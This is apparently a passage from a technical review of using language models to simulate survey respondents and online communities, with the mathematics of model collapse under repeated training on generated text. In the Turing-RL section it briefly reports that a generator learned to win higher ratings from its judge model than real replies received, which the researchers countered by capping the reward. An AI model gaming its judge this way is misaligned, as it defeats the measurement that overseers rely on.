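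They applied these checks to a 2024 survey about artificial intelligence across the European Union, using four commercial models and several statistical methods trained on real answers. On general attitudes to AI, a random forest, one of the statistical methods, predicted individuals best. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the real answers, against 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini. But the spread of its predictions was only 48 percent of the real spread, against 85 percent for GPT-4.1 mini, whose overall distribution was also closer to the real one.

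The best prediction for a person is the average answer of everyone with the same profile. Averaging removes the differences among those people, so the best predictions vary less than real answers. For these predictions, the ratio of predicted spread to real spread equals their correlation with the real answers, so a correlation of 0.52 should come with about 52 percent of the real spread. The random forest came close to this. GPT-4.1 mini's answers varied much more than its correlation of 0.38 implies, so most of the extra variation was unrelated to who held which view.

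That variety is useful for making a synthetic corpus look like a community, but harmful when filling in one person's missing answer. It can also be excessive. Grok 4.1 Fast's answers were a third more spread out than the real ones, and their average was clearly wrong. All four models also made people seem too negative about specific uses of AI at work, by 0.26 to 0.69 points on a 1-to-4 scale. Even so, several models ranked age and education groups in roughly the right order on the broader questions, so a researcher might learn which groups are more favourable but not how favourable they are.

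Under the framework, developers should decide what the synthetic data must get right before judging them. A developer who wants training examples for a stance classifier would check the link between wording and stance, while one who wants to estimate support for a proposal would check the share of responses taking each stance. Both checks need real answers for comparison. The 2024 survey predates the release of all four models, so this test does not rule out the possibility that they recalled answers from training either.

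### Correcting the model with a small real sample

A developer who can afford a few hundred real interviews can combine them with a large synthetic sample using *prediction-powered inference*. This method takes the model's average answer and subtracts the model's average error, which the developer measures on the real interviews.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question for 10,000 profiles, and 62 percent of the answers are yes. The developer also asks 500 real people the question and has the model answer for the same 500. For this group, 61 percent of the model's answers are yes, but only 54 percent of the people say yes, so the model overestimates by 7 points. The corrected estimate for the 10,000 profiles is 62 − 7 = 55 percent.

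If the 500 people are a random sample of the population that the 10,000 profiles describe, the correction removes the model's average bias, whatever its cause. Its precision depends on how much the model's error varies from person to person, which statisticians call the *residual variance*. A model that is wrong by the same amount for everyone is easy to correct. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, is

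√(residual variance ÷ 500 + variance of the model's answers ÷ 10,000).

With a residual variance of 0.15, the standard error is about 1.8 points, compared with 2.2 points for the 500 interviews alone. To get the same precision without the model, the developer would need about 770 interviews. Adding more synthetic answers would barely reduce the error, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 interviews.

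The gain disappears when the model's errors vary about as much as people's answers do, which in this example happens once the model is wrong about roughly 24 percent of people. The better models that Shor and colleagues tested were wrong about 28 to 30 percent of people. At 30 percent, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the model.

A refinement of the method prevents this loss by multiplying the model's contribution by a weight estimated from the real sample. When the model is useless, the weight falls to about zero and the estimate becomes the ordinary average of the real answers. When Shor and colleagues count all of a model's answers, not only the confident ones, the highest correlation between synthetic and real answers is 0.43. At that level, 500 interviews combined with synthetic answers would give about the same precision as 610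 interviews alone, a real gain but far from enough to replace the people.

The correction applies only to the question, population and model version on which the developer measured the error. An update to the model between the two rounds of answers would make the correction invalid. A correction for approval of Trump would not fix the estimate for zoning, because the model's errors on the two questions were so different.

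The correction also does little for small groups, which researchers often hope to reach with synthetic respondents. Black Republicans made up 121 of the 17,673 respondents in the survey that Shor and colleagues used, so a random sample of 500 people would include three or four of them, too few to measure the model's error for that group. If nobody has answered the question, the developer can't measure the error and so can't subtract it.

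## Predicting how online communities react to particular events

Online communities respond to a news story in their own words and vote on the responses, whereas people who answer a survey choose among fixed options. To predict a community's reaction, a model has to get both the stance and the tone right for a particular story. In an early attempt, Jiang and colleagues built CommunityLM (2022) by fine-tuning the small model GPT-2 on tweets from opposing political communities. Three studies from 2024 modeled communities in different ways.

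### Models built from a community's posts

In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) worked with tweets about dieting and body image. They grouped users who often retweeted one another into six communities, ranging from a pro-anorexia group to critics of diet culture. For each community, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3 on up to 10,000 tweets. Every training example paired an instruction such as "What would you tweet?" with the exact text of a real tweet.

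Language models shaped the training data in two ways. From the larger communities, the team kept only the 10,000 tweets that another language model scored as most predictable, which removed the oddest ones before training. The team also added 52,000 general instructions and answers from Alpaca, a collection written by an OpenAI model, so that the copies could still follow requests. The Alpaca examples outnumbered the tweets by at least five to one.

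Each copy then generated tweets on 27 topics, such as fasting, that rarely came up in its training tweets. A classifier trained to tell the six communities apart scored 0.74 on real tweets, 0.53 on the copies' tweets, and 0.40 on tweets from an untuned model that had 250 real tweets in its prompt. But for the community that discussed weight-loss drugs, the fine-tuned copy's tweets were more than twice as far in meaning from the real ones as the prompted model's were.

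The topics were less new than they look. Their words were rare in the training tweets partly because the team had deleted hashtags, where those words usually appeared. The team also compared the generated tweets with everything the community had written rather than with its tweets on the same topic. So the generated tweets sounded like their communities, but the experiment can't show whether they predicted what those communities thought about a new subject. Chu and colleagues raise this caution themselves.

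*Community-Cross-Instruct* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to turn Reddit comments into training data. GPT-4o read batches of 50 comments on one topic from each of several subreddits, the separate forums that make up Reddit. It then made up questions and wrote one short answer per question for each subreddit. The team fine-tuned smaller models on the open-ended questions and tested them on multiple-choice ones. All the training text is therefore in GPT-4o's wording, and giving a single answer for a whole subreddit leaves out minority views.

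On political topics left out of the training data, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 matched the answer key 63 percent of the time, while an untuned GPT-3.5 told which subreddit to answer for matched it 64 percent. For Llama-3.1, the figures were 56 percent with fine-tuning and 55 percent without. On diet subreddits, the fine-tuned models scored two or three points higher than the untuned ones.

GPT-4o had also written the answer key. People familiar with the subject read the subreddits and answered a sample of the questions, and their answers matched the key 50 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the subreddit. A model that scores 60 percent may therefore have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of a community more than the community's views. When He and colleagues tried asking the subreddits directly, moderators deleted the posts and some banned the accounts.

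Subramanyam, Chou and colleagues (2024) trained a separate copy of Llama 2 for each of 30 subreddits to predict how its members would vote on a comment, in *Enabling Cross-Platform Comparison of Online Communities Using Content and Opinion Similarity*. They used no generated text. Given a post and a comment, each copy chose between a high score (at least 25 more upvotes than downvotes) and a low one (−2 or less). The F1 scores ranged from 0.65 on a forum for liberal gun owners to 0.90 on r/politics, while the same model without this training scored 0.35 to 0.48.

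Votes directly record a community's approval, so this is the cleanest data of the three. However, the method can only evaluate existing comments, and it ignores those that scored between the two cutoffs. When the team applied one subreddit's model to another community, they made it skip posts unlike those in its training data, since a model of r/politics would predict opinions about video games poorly. This rule also skips stories on unfamiliar subjects.

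All three studies used models that are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ability.

### Reactions to 2,166 news stories

Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with Care*, tested newer models on reactions to particular articles. Their benchmark, CARE, uses 2020 Reddit posts that mentioned the coronavirus and linked to a news story. It defines the community's reaction to each post as its most upvoted direct replies, up to five. After sampling at most one post per subreddit per month, they had 9,947 real comments on 2,166 articles in 207 subreddits.

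Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each wrote one comment per post under three prompts. The simplest included only the headline and the first 500 characters of the article. The second added the subreddit's name. The third also included the subreddit's own description, the fact that the news was from 2020, and an instruction to reason about the community's values before writing.

GPT-5 then described the tone of every comment, real or simulated, with one adjective, such as "sarcastic" or "hopeful". A fixed list classifies each of the 362 adjectives as expressing a positive, negative, or neutral/mixed attitude.

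Wen and colleagues first averaged these labels over all the posts in each subreddit to get a profile. Conditioning improved the profiles considerably. Given the subreddit's name, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the 207 communities much more accurately by how positive they were and by how varied their tones were. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved more gradually and did best with the reasoning prompt.

The improvement mostly disappeared when the comments were scored article by article. In the table, the attitude hit rate is the share of simulated comments whose attitude matched the community's. The rank correlation measures how well the simulated comments ranked the posts from most negative to most positive reaction, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation.

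| Source of the comments | Attitude hit rate | Rank correlation | Distinct tones | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, article only | 0.63 | 0.27 | 128 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with name | 0.62 | 0.31 | 139 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 0.60 | 0.30 | 139 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, article only | 0.59 | 0.13 | 112 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with name | 0.63 | 0.34 | 119 | 28% |
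| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.62 | 0.31 | 130 | 23% |
| Most upvoted real comment | 0.68 | 0.57 | 206 | 24% |
| Tone chosen at random | 0.40 | −0.01 | 362 | 0.3% |
| All real comments | – | – | 328 | 22% |

A model can reproduce a community's overall profile of reactions and still mispredict its reactions to individual articles. Suppose a subreddit reacts positively to half of the news articles it shares and negatively to the rest. A model that predicts positive reactions to a random half of those articles, and negative reactions to the others, matches the profile exactly but has only a 50% chance of being right about any one article.

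Sarcasm followed this pattern in CARE. The reasoning prompt cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of sarcastic comments from 37 to 22 percent, the same as in the real comments. Yet the share of its comments whose tone matched at least one real reply to the same post fell from 36 to 31 percent. The prompt made the overall amount of sarcasm realistic but did not improve how well the tone of comments fit individual posts.

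Both models also made communities sound too negative about stories they had received neutrally or well, and no prompt removed this bias.

### How far the CARE results can be trusted

The simulated comments had much less variety in tone than the real ones. The models used 112 to 139 distinct tones, 33 to 46 percent fewer than the 206 found when only the most upvoted real comment on each post is counted. The full set of real comments contained 328 tones, but comparing against it exaggerates the gap because it had more than four times as many comments as the simulated set, and a larger collection naturally contains more rare tones.

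The hit rate also had little room to rise. The most upvoted real comment scored only 0.68, even though it is part of the reaction it is compared with. Random tones scored 0.40, and the models' scores were 68 to 82 percent of the way from there to 0.68. The benchmark has no reference score for a program that always answers "negative", which might do well on pandemic news.

The rank correlation had more room to improve, and the subreddit's name did raise it for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 0.13 to 0.34. Wen and colleagues treat this as recovery from an unusually poor start, since the model only caught up with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is reasonable, but the name still had some use at the level of single articles.

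Wen and colleagues also report that conditioning improves predictions for some communities and worsens them for others. With the reasoning prompt instead of the article-only prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched tones better in 71 subreddits and worse in 103. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in 88 and worse in 88.

Most of this could be chance, because each subreddit has only about 11 posts with one simulated comment each. If every comment had an independent 40 percent chance of matching under both prompts, about 36 of the 207 subreddits would get the same score twice, and the rest would split about evenly between gains and losses. In the actual results, 33 subreddits were unchanged for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's even split between gains and losses is what chance would produce if the prompt made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 71 gains and 103 losses are unlikely to be chance,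 so the reasoning prompt probably did make its tones worse on average. Neither result identifies particular communities for which conditioning works badly.

The labels are another weak point. Three annotators accepted about 96 percent of GPT-5's labels in a sample of 207, but accepting a suggested word is easier than choosing the same word independently. The choice of word often affects the score, since "critical" and "skeptical" count as different tones. The fixed list also classifies every sarcastic comment as negative, including one that mocks the opponents of a measure the writer supports.

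All the events date from 2020, long before either model's knowledge cutoff. CARE therefore doesn't test the hardest of the three kinds of unseen topic, an event the model has never read about. The models may have read the articles, later histories of the pandemic, or even the Reddit threads themselves. Any such exposure should have made the task easier, so the modest scores give no reason to expect better results on fresh news. Knowledge of later events could also have hurt some predictions, since only the reasoning prompt gave the date.

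The 2,194 posts in the final set cover 2,166 different articles, so almost every article appears in only one subreddit. The benchmark therefore can't measure whether a model would predict two communities' different reactions to the same story, which is the most direct test of conditioning.

The prompts also gave the models little information about each community. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) supplied more, with 12,149 questions drawn from 6,919 subreddits. In one task, a model reads a post and about four real comments and picks the comment the community liked most. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Models did better with raw past conversations in the prompt than with a summary of the community written by GPT-4o, so a model's paraphrase loses useful information. They did worse on small subreddits than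 on popular ones, which is a problem for simulating communities that are hard to reach. The posts run from December 2020 to September 2025, but the main results pool all the years, so they don't separately measure predictions about events after the models' training cutoffs.

### Training on real replies

More information in the prompt helps a little. Two 2026 methods instead train a model on what people actually wrote. Both start from Qwen3-8B and simulate individual users.

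Training usually rewards a generated reply only for resembling the real one. A reply with the right emotion and the wrong stance can then earn as much as one with the wrong emotion and the right stance, so the model gets no signal about which part to fix. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore also trains the model to describe what lies behind a person's reply, along six "state dimensions": belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and manner of communicating. These descriptions, such as "empathy toward victims" for a post about a wildfire, are called latent states, and a judge model scores how well they fit the person's real reply. When the trained model answers a new post, it reasons about these states before writing the reply.

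The Humanual benchmark contains 216,000 responses by 26,000 users, including YouTube comments on BBC and CNN videos, book reviews, advice on family disputes, comments on political blogs, chatbot conversations and business emails. A judge model scores each generated reply from 0 to 100. It picks out up to three key points in the real reply, checks how many of them the generated reply makes, and lowers the score for unsupported additions.

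HumanLM averaged 13.2 across six datasets, against 9.5 for the untrained model and 10.4 for the best alternative. Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 16.3 percent over the best alternative on each dataset. On news comments, the dataset most like a community's reaction to events, HumanLM scored 9.6 and the next best method 7.9. These improvements are real, but the scores were very low to begin with, and the generated replies still miss most of what people actually said. Models trained only to imitate users' replies picked up their tone but often took the opposite side.

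In a separate study, 111 people replied to a post about a personal dispute and then rated three simulated versions of their reply. HumanLM's version was closest to the person's own for 41 percent of them, against 31 and 28 percent for the other two models. The paper gives two figures, 55.9 and 68.6 percent, for the share who found HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, so the comparison between models is more reliable.

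Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, argue against training a model to match a single reply, because the same person could have answered in many ways. In their method, Turing-RL, a judge model is given a person's past comments, the real reply and a generated one, and rates from 1 to 7 which reply the person more likely wrote. Training rewards the generator for high ratings, but the team capped the reward at 5 because in early runs the generator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

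They then asked 360 people to pick the real reply from pairs, so a perfect imitation would be chosen 50 percent of the time:

| Training method | Chatbot conversations | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating real replies | 49% | 41% |
| Rewarding similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, Turing-RL was clearly better than plain imitation but no better than the similarity reward. In chatbot conversations, people picked its messages as real slightly more often than they picked the real messages.

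A generated reply can fool a reader without predicting the real reaction. On a 0-to-100 scale like HumanLM's, a version of Turing-RL scored only 4.7 in chat and 3.3 on Reddit for similarity to what the person actually said. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable because any single reply is hard to predict. Neither study's main tests compare a set of generated replies with the community's mix of stances.

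Wu and colleagues sorted the posts in every dataset except the chatbot conversations by date and tested on the latest 8 percent, so the test posts are new but the users are the same ones the model trained on. The news comments run to September 2025, some months after the release of Qwen3-8B, so a few test videos may show events the base model had never read about. Wu and colleagues don't report results for those videos separately. Wang and colleagues held out two whole subreddits, r/tifu and r/worldnews, along with all their test users, which is a good test of new communities. But the Reddit collection was published in 2020, so no event in it is more recent than that. Neither team held out a topic or designed its tests around a knowledge cutoff.

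### How to test a reaction to a new event

A proper test would have to start before the event. The researchers would choose the models, subreddits and prompts in advance, switch off any search tool, and collect a few months of past comments from each subreddit. When a major story broke, they would have the models write simulated comments based on the first reports, and store them before the real threads had many comments. The models could not then have seen the real comments in training. The researchers would use stories that several of the chosen subreddits discuss, to separate differences between communities from differences in the news they share.

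They would also need many more comments per story. Suppose that on the hypothetical forum, where 10 percent of members usually oppose a proposal, a scandal raises opposition to 30 percent. With five real comments, as in CARE, the measured share would typically be off by about 20 points by chance, as much as the change itself. With 100 comments drawn at random from the thread, the typical error would be under 5 points. Each model would also need to write about 100 comments, so that its mix of opinions can be compared with the real one.

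The main score should measure how much of the change from the community's usual behaviour a model predicts. A model that predicted 12 percent opposition after the scandal would have produced a plausible profile but missed nearly the whole shift, while one that predicted 25 percent would have captured three quarters of it. The comparison therefore needs a baseline that repeats the forum's average from earlier months, which is easy to compute without a language model. It also needs a random redraw of the real comments, as in the survey studies.

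People who don't know which comments are real should label some of them, and the labelling model should label some comments twice to measure how often its labels change. The researchers would then repeat the procedure on dozens of unrelated stories, because 100 comments on one scandal are evidence about only one event. Some of the stories should be unexpected, because arguments about an election or a scheduled court ruling are in the training data long before the result. Finally, as with surveys, the researchers would run the same models on similar stories from before the models' training cutoffs to measure the effect of memory.

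## The mathematics of training repeatedly on generated text

In the studies covered so far, developers train on a synthetic corpus only once. But a developer can also use the downstream model to write the next corpus, and text from earlier models can end up in collections that later developers mistake for real discourse. Each round in such a chain is a *model generation*. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues named the damage that builds up along the chain *model collapse*. Researchers now use the term for several kinds of damage, which explains much of their disagreement about how serious it is. A few cases small enough to work out by hand show where the damage comes from.

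### Sampling the forum again at a low temperature

One round of sampling at temperature 0.5 reduced the opposition's share on the hypothetical forum. If a second model learns the new shares exactly and also writes at temperature 0.5, sampling squares and rescales them again. The result is the same as raising the original shares to the fourth power and rescaling once.

| Round | Support | Unsure | Oppose |
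|---|---|---|---|
| Real forum | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.00006% |

Each round raises the ratio between two shares to the power of one divided by the temperature. At temperature 0.5, supporters who start out six times as numerous as opponents become 36, 1,296 and then 1.7 million times as numerous over three rounds. A temperature closer to 1 only delays this. At 0.9, ten rounds leave 87 percent support and 0.5 percent opposition.

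As before, this treats a stance as a single choice, although in practice temperature acts on each word. At a temperature of exactly 1, the shares would never change if each model learned them perfectly.

### Why finite samples are enough

No model learns the shares perfectly, because it is trained on a limited number of posts. Suppose each generation is trained on 100 replies sampled from the previous one at temperature 1. The share of opponents then moves by chance about 3 points up or down in the first round. Averaged over many chains, the share stays at 10 percent. But a stance that reaches zero in one chain cannot return, so every chain eventually ends with a single stance.

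The average also determines how often chains end at each extreme. If every chain ends at either 0 or 100 percent opposition and the average is still 10 percent, then 10 percent of chains must end in unanimous opposition. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, state the same result for language models trained only on their own output. With 100 replies per round, a chain takes about 65 rounds on average to reach 0 or 100 percent.

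Each round of training multiplies the average chance that two replies disagree by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of replies the model learns from. Two replies from the new model have a 1/n chance of copying the same training reply, in which case they agree. Otherwise, they are as likely to disagree as two replies from the previous model. On the forum, the chance of disagreement starts at 54 percent and averages 20 percent after 100 rounds of training on 100 replies each.

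The same factor appears for quantities on a scale, such as sentiment scores. Suppose each round fits a Gaussian, the bell curve defined by a mean and a variance, to n scores, then draws n new scores from the fitted curve for the next round. The *maximum-likelihood* fit picks the curve under which the observed scores are most probable, and its variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their own mean. This tends to be slightly too small, because the scores lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. The expected variance is therefore multiplied by (1 − 1/n) each round. With n = 100, an average of 0.99^100, or 37 percent, of the variance is left after 100 rounds. A few runs that keep an unusually large variance pull up this average, and the median run keeps only about 13 percent.

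The variance still shrinks to zero in almost every chain when each round uses the standard unbiased estimate, which divides by n − 1 instead of n and keeps the expected variance the same in every round. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but gains and losses of equal size don't cancel when they multiply, so a rise of 10 percent followed by a fall of 10 percent leaves 99 percent of the original. The logarithm of the variance therefore drifts down by about 1/n per round. Its random swings grow only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the drift eventually exceeds them.

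With n = 100, the median chain has 36 percent of its original variance left after 100 rounds and 0.004 percent after 1,000. The average variance across chains stays at its starting value because a shrinking minority of chains have more variance than they started with, about one in four after 100 rounds and about one in eighty after 1,000.

Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that the variance goes to zero with probability one if the sum of one divided by the sample size, taken over all rounds, grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the variance does not go to zero. The sum grows without limit when the sample size is constant, and also when it increases as 100, 200, 300 and so on. But in the second case the median chain would need around 10³⁰ rounds to lose half its variance, so a proof that the variance converges to zero is of little use for predicting what will happen in any chain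 that people actually run.

Under the maximum-likelihood fit, the variance lost within chains reappears as differences between them. The mean of each chain drifts by chance, and its average squared distance from the starting mean equals the average variance lost. After 100 rounds with n = 100, a chain's fitted curve retains 37 percent of the original variance on average, and the other 63 percent lies between the means of different chains. If a hundred developers each ran this loop on data from the same community, each would end up with a distribution that was too narrow, and the means of those distributions would be right only on average.

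### Replacing old data or keeping it

In the loops above, the developer discards each corpus after one use, which is called *replacement*. Under *accumulation*, the developer adds each new corpus to all the earlier ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features.

In a simple case, the first model estimates a single number, such as the average sentiment of a community, from a batch of real posts and is off by a chance error e₁. It then writes a second batch of posts, whose average is off by e₁ plus a new chance error e₂.

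- **Replacement.** The second model sees only the second batch, so its error is e₁ + e₂. After n rounds, the error is the sum of n independent errors, and its expected square is n times that of the first model.
- **Accumulation.** The second model averages both batches, so its error is e₁ + e₂/2. The third batch is off by e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃, and averaging all three gives e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3. The error from round i always ends up divided by i, because that batch is one of i when it arrives.

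In linear regression with d features, T examples per round and noise of variance σ², the expected error of the first fit is σ²d/(T − d − 1). If each round's generated data replaces the earlier data, the expected error after n rounds is n times as large. If the generated data is added to the earlier data, round i contributes an error scaled by 1/i, or 1/i² once squared. The first fit's error is then multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With 10 features and 100 examples per round, the error after ten rounds is 1.12σ² under replacement and 0.17σ² under accumulation.

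Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider an intermediate case where each new corpus is purely synthetic but larger than the last, so that model n trains on n batches. The error then grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which increases without limit, but very slowly. Accumulation therefore keeps the error bounded because it retains the old data, and a larger corpus alone is not enough. In the table, the error of the first model is 1.

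| Round | Replacement | Growing synthetic corpus | Accumulation | Only real data, one new batch per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the π²/6 factor beyond regression. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reuse the same inputs in every round and calculate averages over many chains. Ott allows new inputs in each round and proves that, under accumulation, each individual chain converges with probability one.

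Accumulation limits the damage but doesn't make the generated data useful. After 100 rounds, the model has 100 times as much data as the first model and 63 percent more squared error. On the forum, 100 real replies give an estimate of 10 percent for the share of opponents, with a typical error of 3 points. Adding 99 batches of generated replies would raise that error to about 3.8 points, so a developer would do better to use only the real replies.

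A company may also keep all its data but train each model on a fixed-size sample because computing power is limited. Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Collapse or Thrive* that models then degrade gradually.

### When keeping the old data is not enough

The ceiling depends on assumptions about the models. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study maximum-likelihood fitting in general, with accumulation, and prove that the error stays small even as the real share of the data approaches zero. Their main conditions are these:

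- Small changes in a model's parameters cause only small, smooth changes in the probabilities it assigns.
- The data carry some information about every parameter.
- All the models in the family give positive probability to the same set of outcomes.
- Each round supplies enough samples, a number that needs to grow only with a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

They then construct models that violate the smoothness condition and collapse even though the old data remain. In one example, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model has one setting, which trims the right-hand edge of this range and moves a little probability to a distant region between 2 and 3. Part of that probability goes into a spike that becomes extremely narrow as the setting rises.

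The first fit is excellent. The largest of n real points falls just short of 1, so the model trims the edge slightly and puts a tiny probability on the distant region. But when that model generates n new points, there is about a one in five chance that at least one lands there. The second model can then give this stray point a very high probability density by placing a narrow spike on it, which requires a much larger parameter value and leaves the model far from the truth after a single synthetic round. In a second construction, the same family of models fails at every sample size, after a number of rounds that can grow arbitrarily slowly with sample size.

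Barzilai and Shamir call these examples artificial and think that ordinary neural networks roughly meet their conditions. The harmful step is still recognisable. A model gives a tiny probability to something that never happened and samples it once, and the next model trains on that sample as real data.

The ceiling fails more directly at low temperature, because the theorems assume that each model writes at temperature 1. If the forum accumulates its corpora and every model writes at 0.5, the shares after ten rounds are 91, 8 and 1.4 percent. Opponents still disappear, but slowly, in step with the shrinking share of real replies. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof by the same group that, with high probability, accumulation without fresh human data drives a model towards either a single outcome or an even split among all outcomes.

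A steady bias has a similar effect. The sum of 1/i² appears only because the errors e₁, e₂, … are as often positive as negative. Suppose every model after the first makes the community look more supportive by the same amount b, as preference tuning could. Accumulation divides these shifts by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. After 100 rounds it is about 4.2b, so a bias of 2 points per round becomes a total bias of about 8. For corpora written by assistant models, this bias matters more than the chance errors, which the theorems handle well.

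Keeping old data can also fail before the final model is trained. Statisticians with thousands of possible features often keep only those most closely related to the labels. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, show that when earlier models supply the labels, the ranking of features can shift until a relevant one is dropped, and no later fit can recover it. Keeping old data helps only if the relevant features still rank above the others when the labels are pooled, because otherwise a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong ranking.

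### Eight meanings of collapse

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term, which some papers mix without saying so. Whether the small cases above count as collapse depends on the definition. The table assumes sampling at temperature 1 and an unbiased fit.

| What counts as collapse | Replacement | Accumulation |
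|---|---|---|
| Error rises catastrophically | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold |
| Error is higher at all than with real data alone | Yes | Yes |
| Error grows without limit | Yes | No |
| Spread shrinks to zero | Yes | No |
| More data stops helping as real data would | Yes | Yes |
| Distinct groups vanish or blur together | Yes | No |
| Rare cases vanish | Yes | No |
| Invented content appears | Not on the forum | Not on the forum, but yes in Barzilai and Shamir's example |

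Schaeffer and colleagues describe a disagreement over a figure in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

For the Gaussian loop, Shumailov and colleagues prove that under replacement the expected squared Wasserstein distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the wandering mean, not from the vanishing tails that Shumailov and colleagues call the mark of collapse. Ott shows that in any single chain the distance still settles at a finite value, because the mean moves in smaller steps as the variance shrinks.

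The unlimited growth also depends on how the variance is estimated. It occurs with the unbiased variance, which divides by n − 1, but with the maximum-likelihood variance, which divides by n, the expected squared distance can never exceed twice the original variance. If collapse is defined as unlimited error, the model therefore collapses with the first formula but not with the second, even though the median chain narrows faster with the second.

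*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes judging collapse by the probability that a single chain ends up more than some fixed distance from the truth, because developers train one chain and never see the average of thousands. By that standard, the Gaussian loop under replacement collapses with either formula.

Schaeffer and colleagues take the loss of rare cases seriously, but they conclude that the catastrophic forecasts mostly depend on deleting all earlier data after each round, which large AI developers don't do when they train on the web. For a community corpus, the loss of rare cases is the definition of model collapse that matters most, because a forum's opponents are a rare case. A developer who fine-tunes a small model on its predecessor's posts may well delete the earlier data.

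### How much real data is enough

Results on this question conflict. In the most alarming one, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) finds that when as little as one training item in 1,000 is synthetic, larger training sets can stop improving a regression model. Barzilai and Shamir note that this setting doesn't involve repeated training on generated data. It mixes real data once with labels from a predictor that differs from the truth.

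The forum example shows that scaling can stop working, in the sense that Dohmatob and colleagues mean, without doing harm. Suppose one reply in 1,000 comes from the generator with 2.2 percent opponents and the rest are real. As the corpus grows, the estimated opposition approaches 9.992 percent instead of 10, and more data in the same proportions can't close that gap. But the gap is smaller than the chance error until the corpus reaches about 15 million replies. If half the replies are synthetic, the gap is 3.9 points, and it matches the chance error at about 60 replies.

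Under a definition based on unlimited error, by contrast, very little real data is enough. In the single-number example under replacement, if a share r of each batch is fresh real data, each new model inherits only (1 − r) of the previous error. The expected squared error then levels off at 1/(1 − (1 − r)²) times that of one real batch. This value is finite for any positive r, so 1 percent real data prevents unlimited growth. However, the squared error is still about 50 times that of one real batch, compared with 5.3 times for 10 percent real data and 1.3 times for half.

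Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, work out the same problem under accumulation, when nobody can tell which items are synthetic and the model averages them all. As long as synthetic items make up less than half of each new batch, the error falls in proportion to one over the number of rounds, as it does with purely real data. Above one half it falls more slowly, and when every item is synthetic it rises to the familiar 1.64. Their exact formula gives these values after 100 rounds, where the error of the first, fully real batch is 1:

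| Synthetic share of each later batch | Error using everything | Error using only the real items |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 1.52 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.63 | 1.00 |

When nine in ten items are synthetic, the error rises at first and takes more than 20 rounds to fall back below its starting point. The last column shows how much not knowing which items are real increases the error. Amin and colleagues prove that weighting all items equally is not always best, and that a simple classifier retrained on the pooled data can stop improving once more than half of each batch is synthetic. In theory, other learning methods keep improving at any level of contamination, but the proof does not account for how much computing they would need.

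Low temperature changes the answer again. Marchi and colleagues describe how the shares move when developers add μ human items for every synthetic one:

change in shares = (shares after temperature − shares) + μ × (human shares − shares)

The first part pulls the forum towards unanimity and the second pulls it back. They balance at a point that depends on μ. At temperature 0.5, if a tenth of the new replies are human, the forum settles at 96 percent support, 3 percent unsure and 1 percent opposed. If half are human, it settles at 77, 17 and 5 percent, and if nine tenths are, at 62, 29 and 9 percent. So a tenth of human text keeps the opponents from disappearing but loses nine out of ten of them. That prevents collapse if collapse means that a group disappears, but not if it means that the corpus misstates the group's size.

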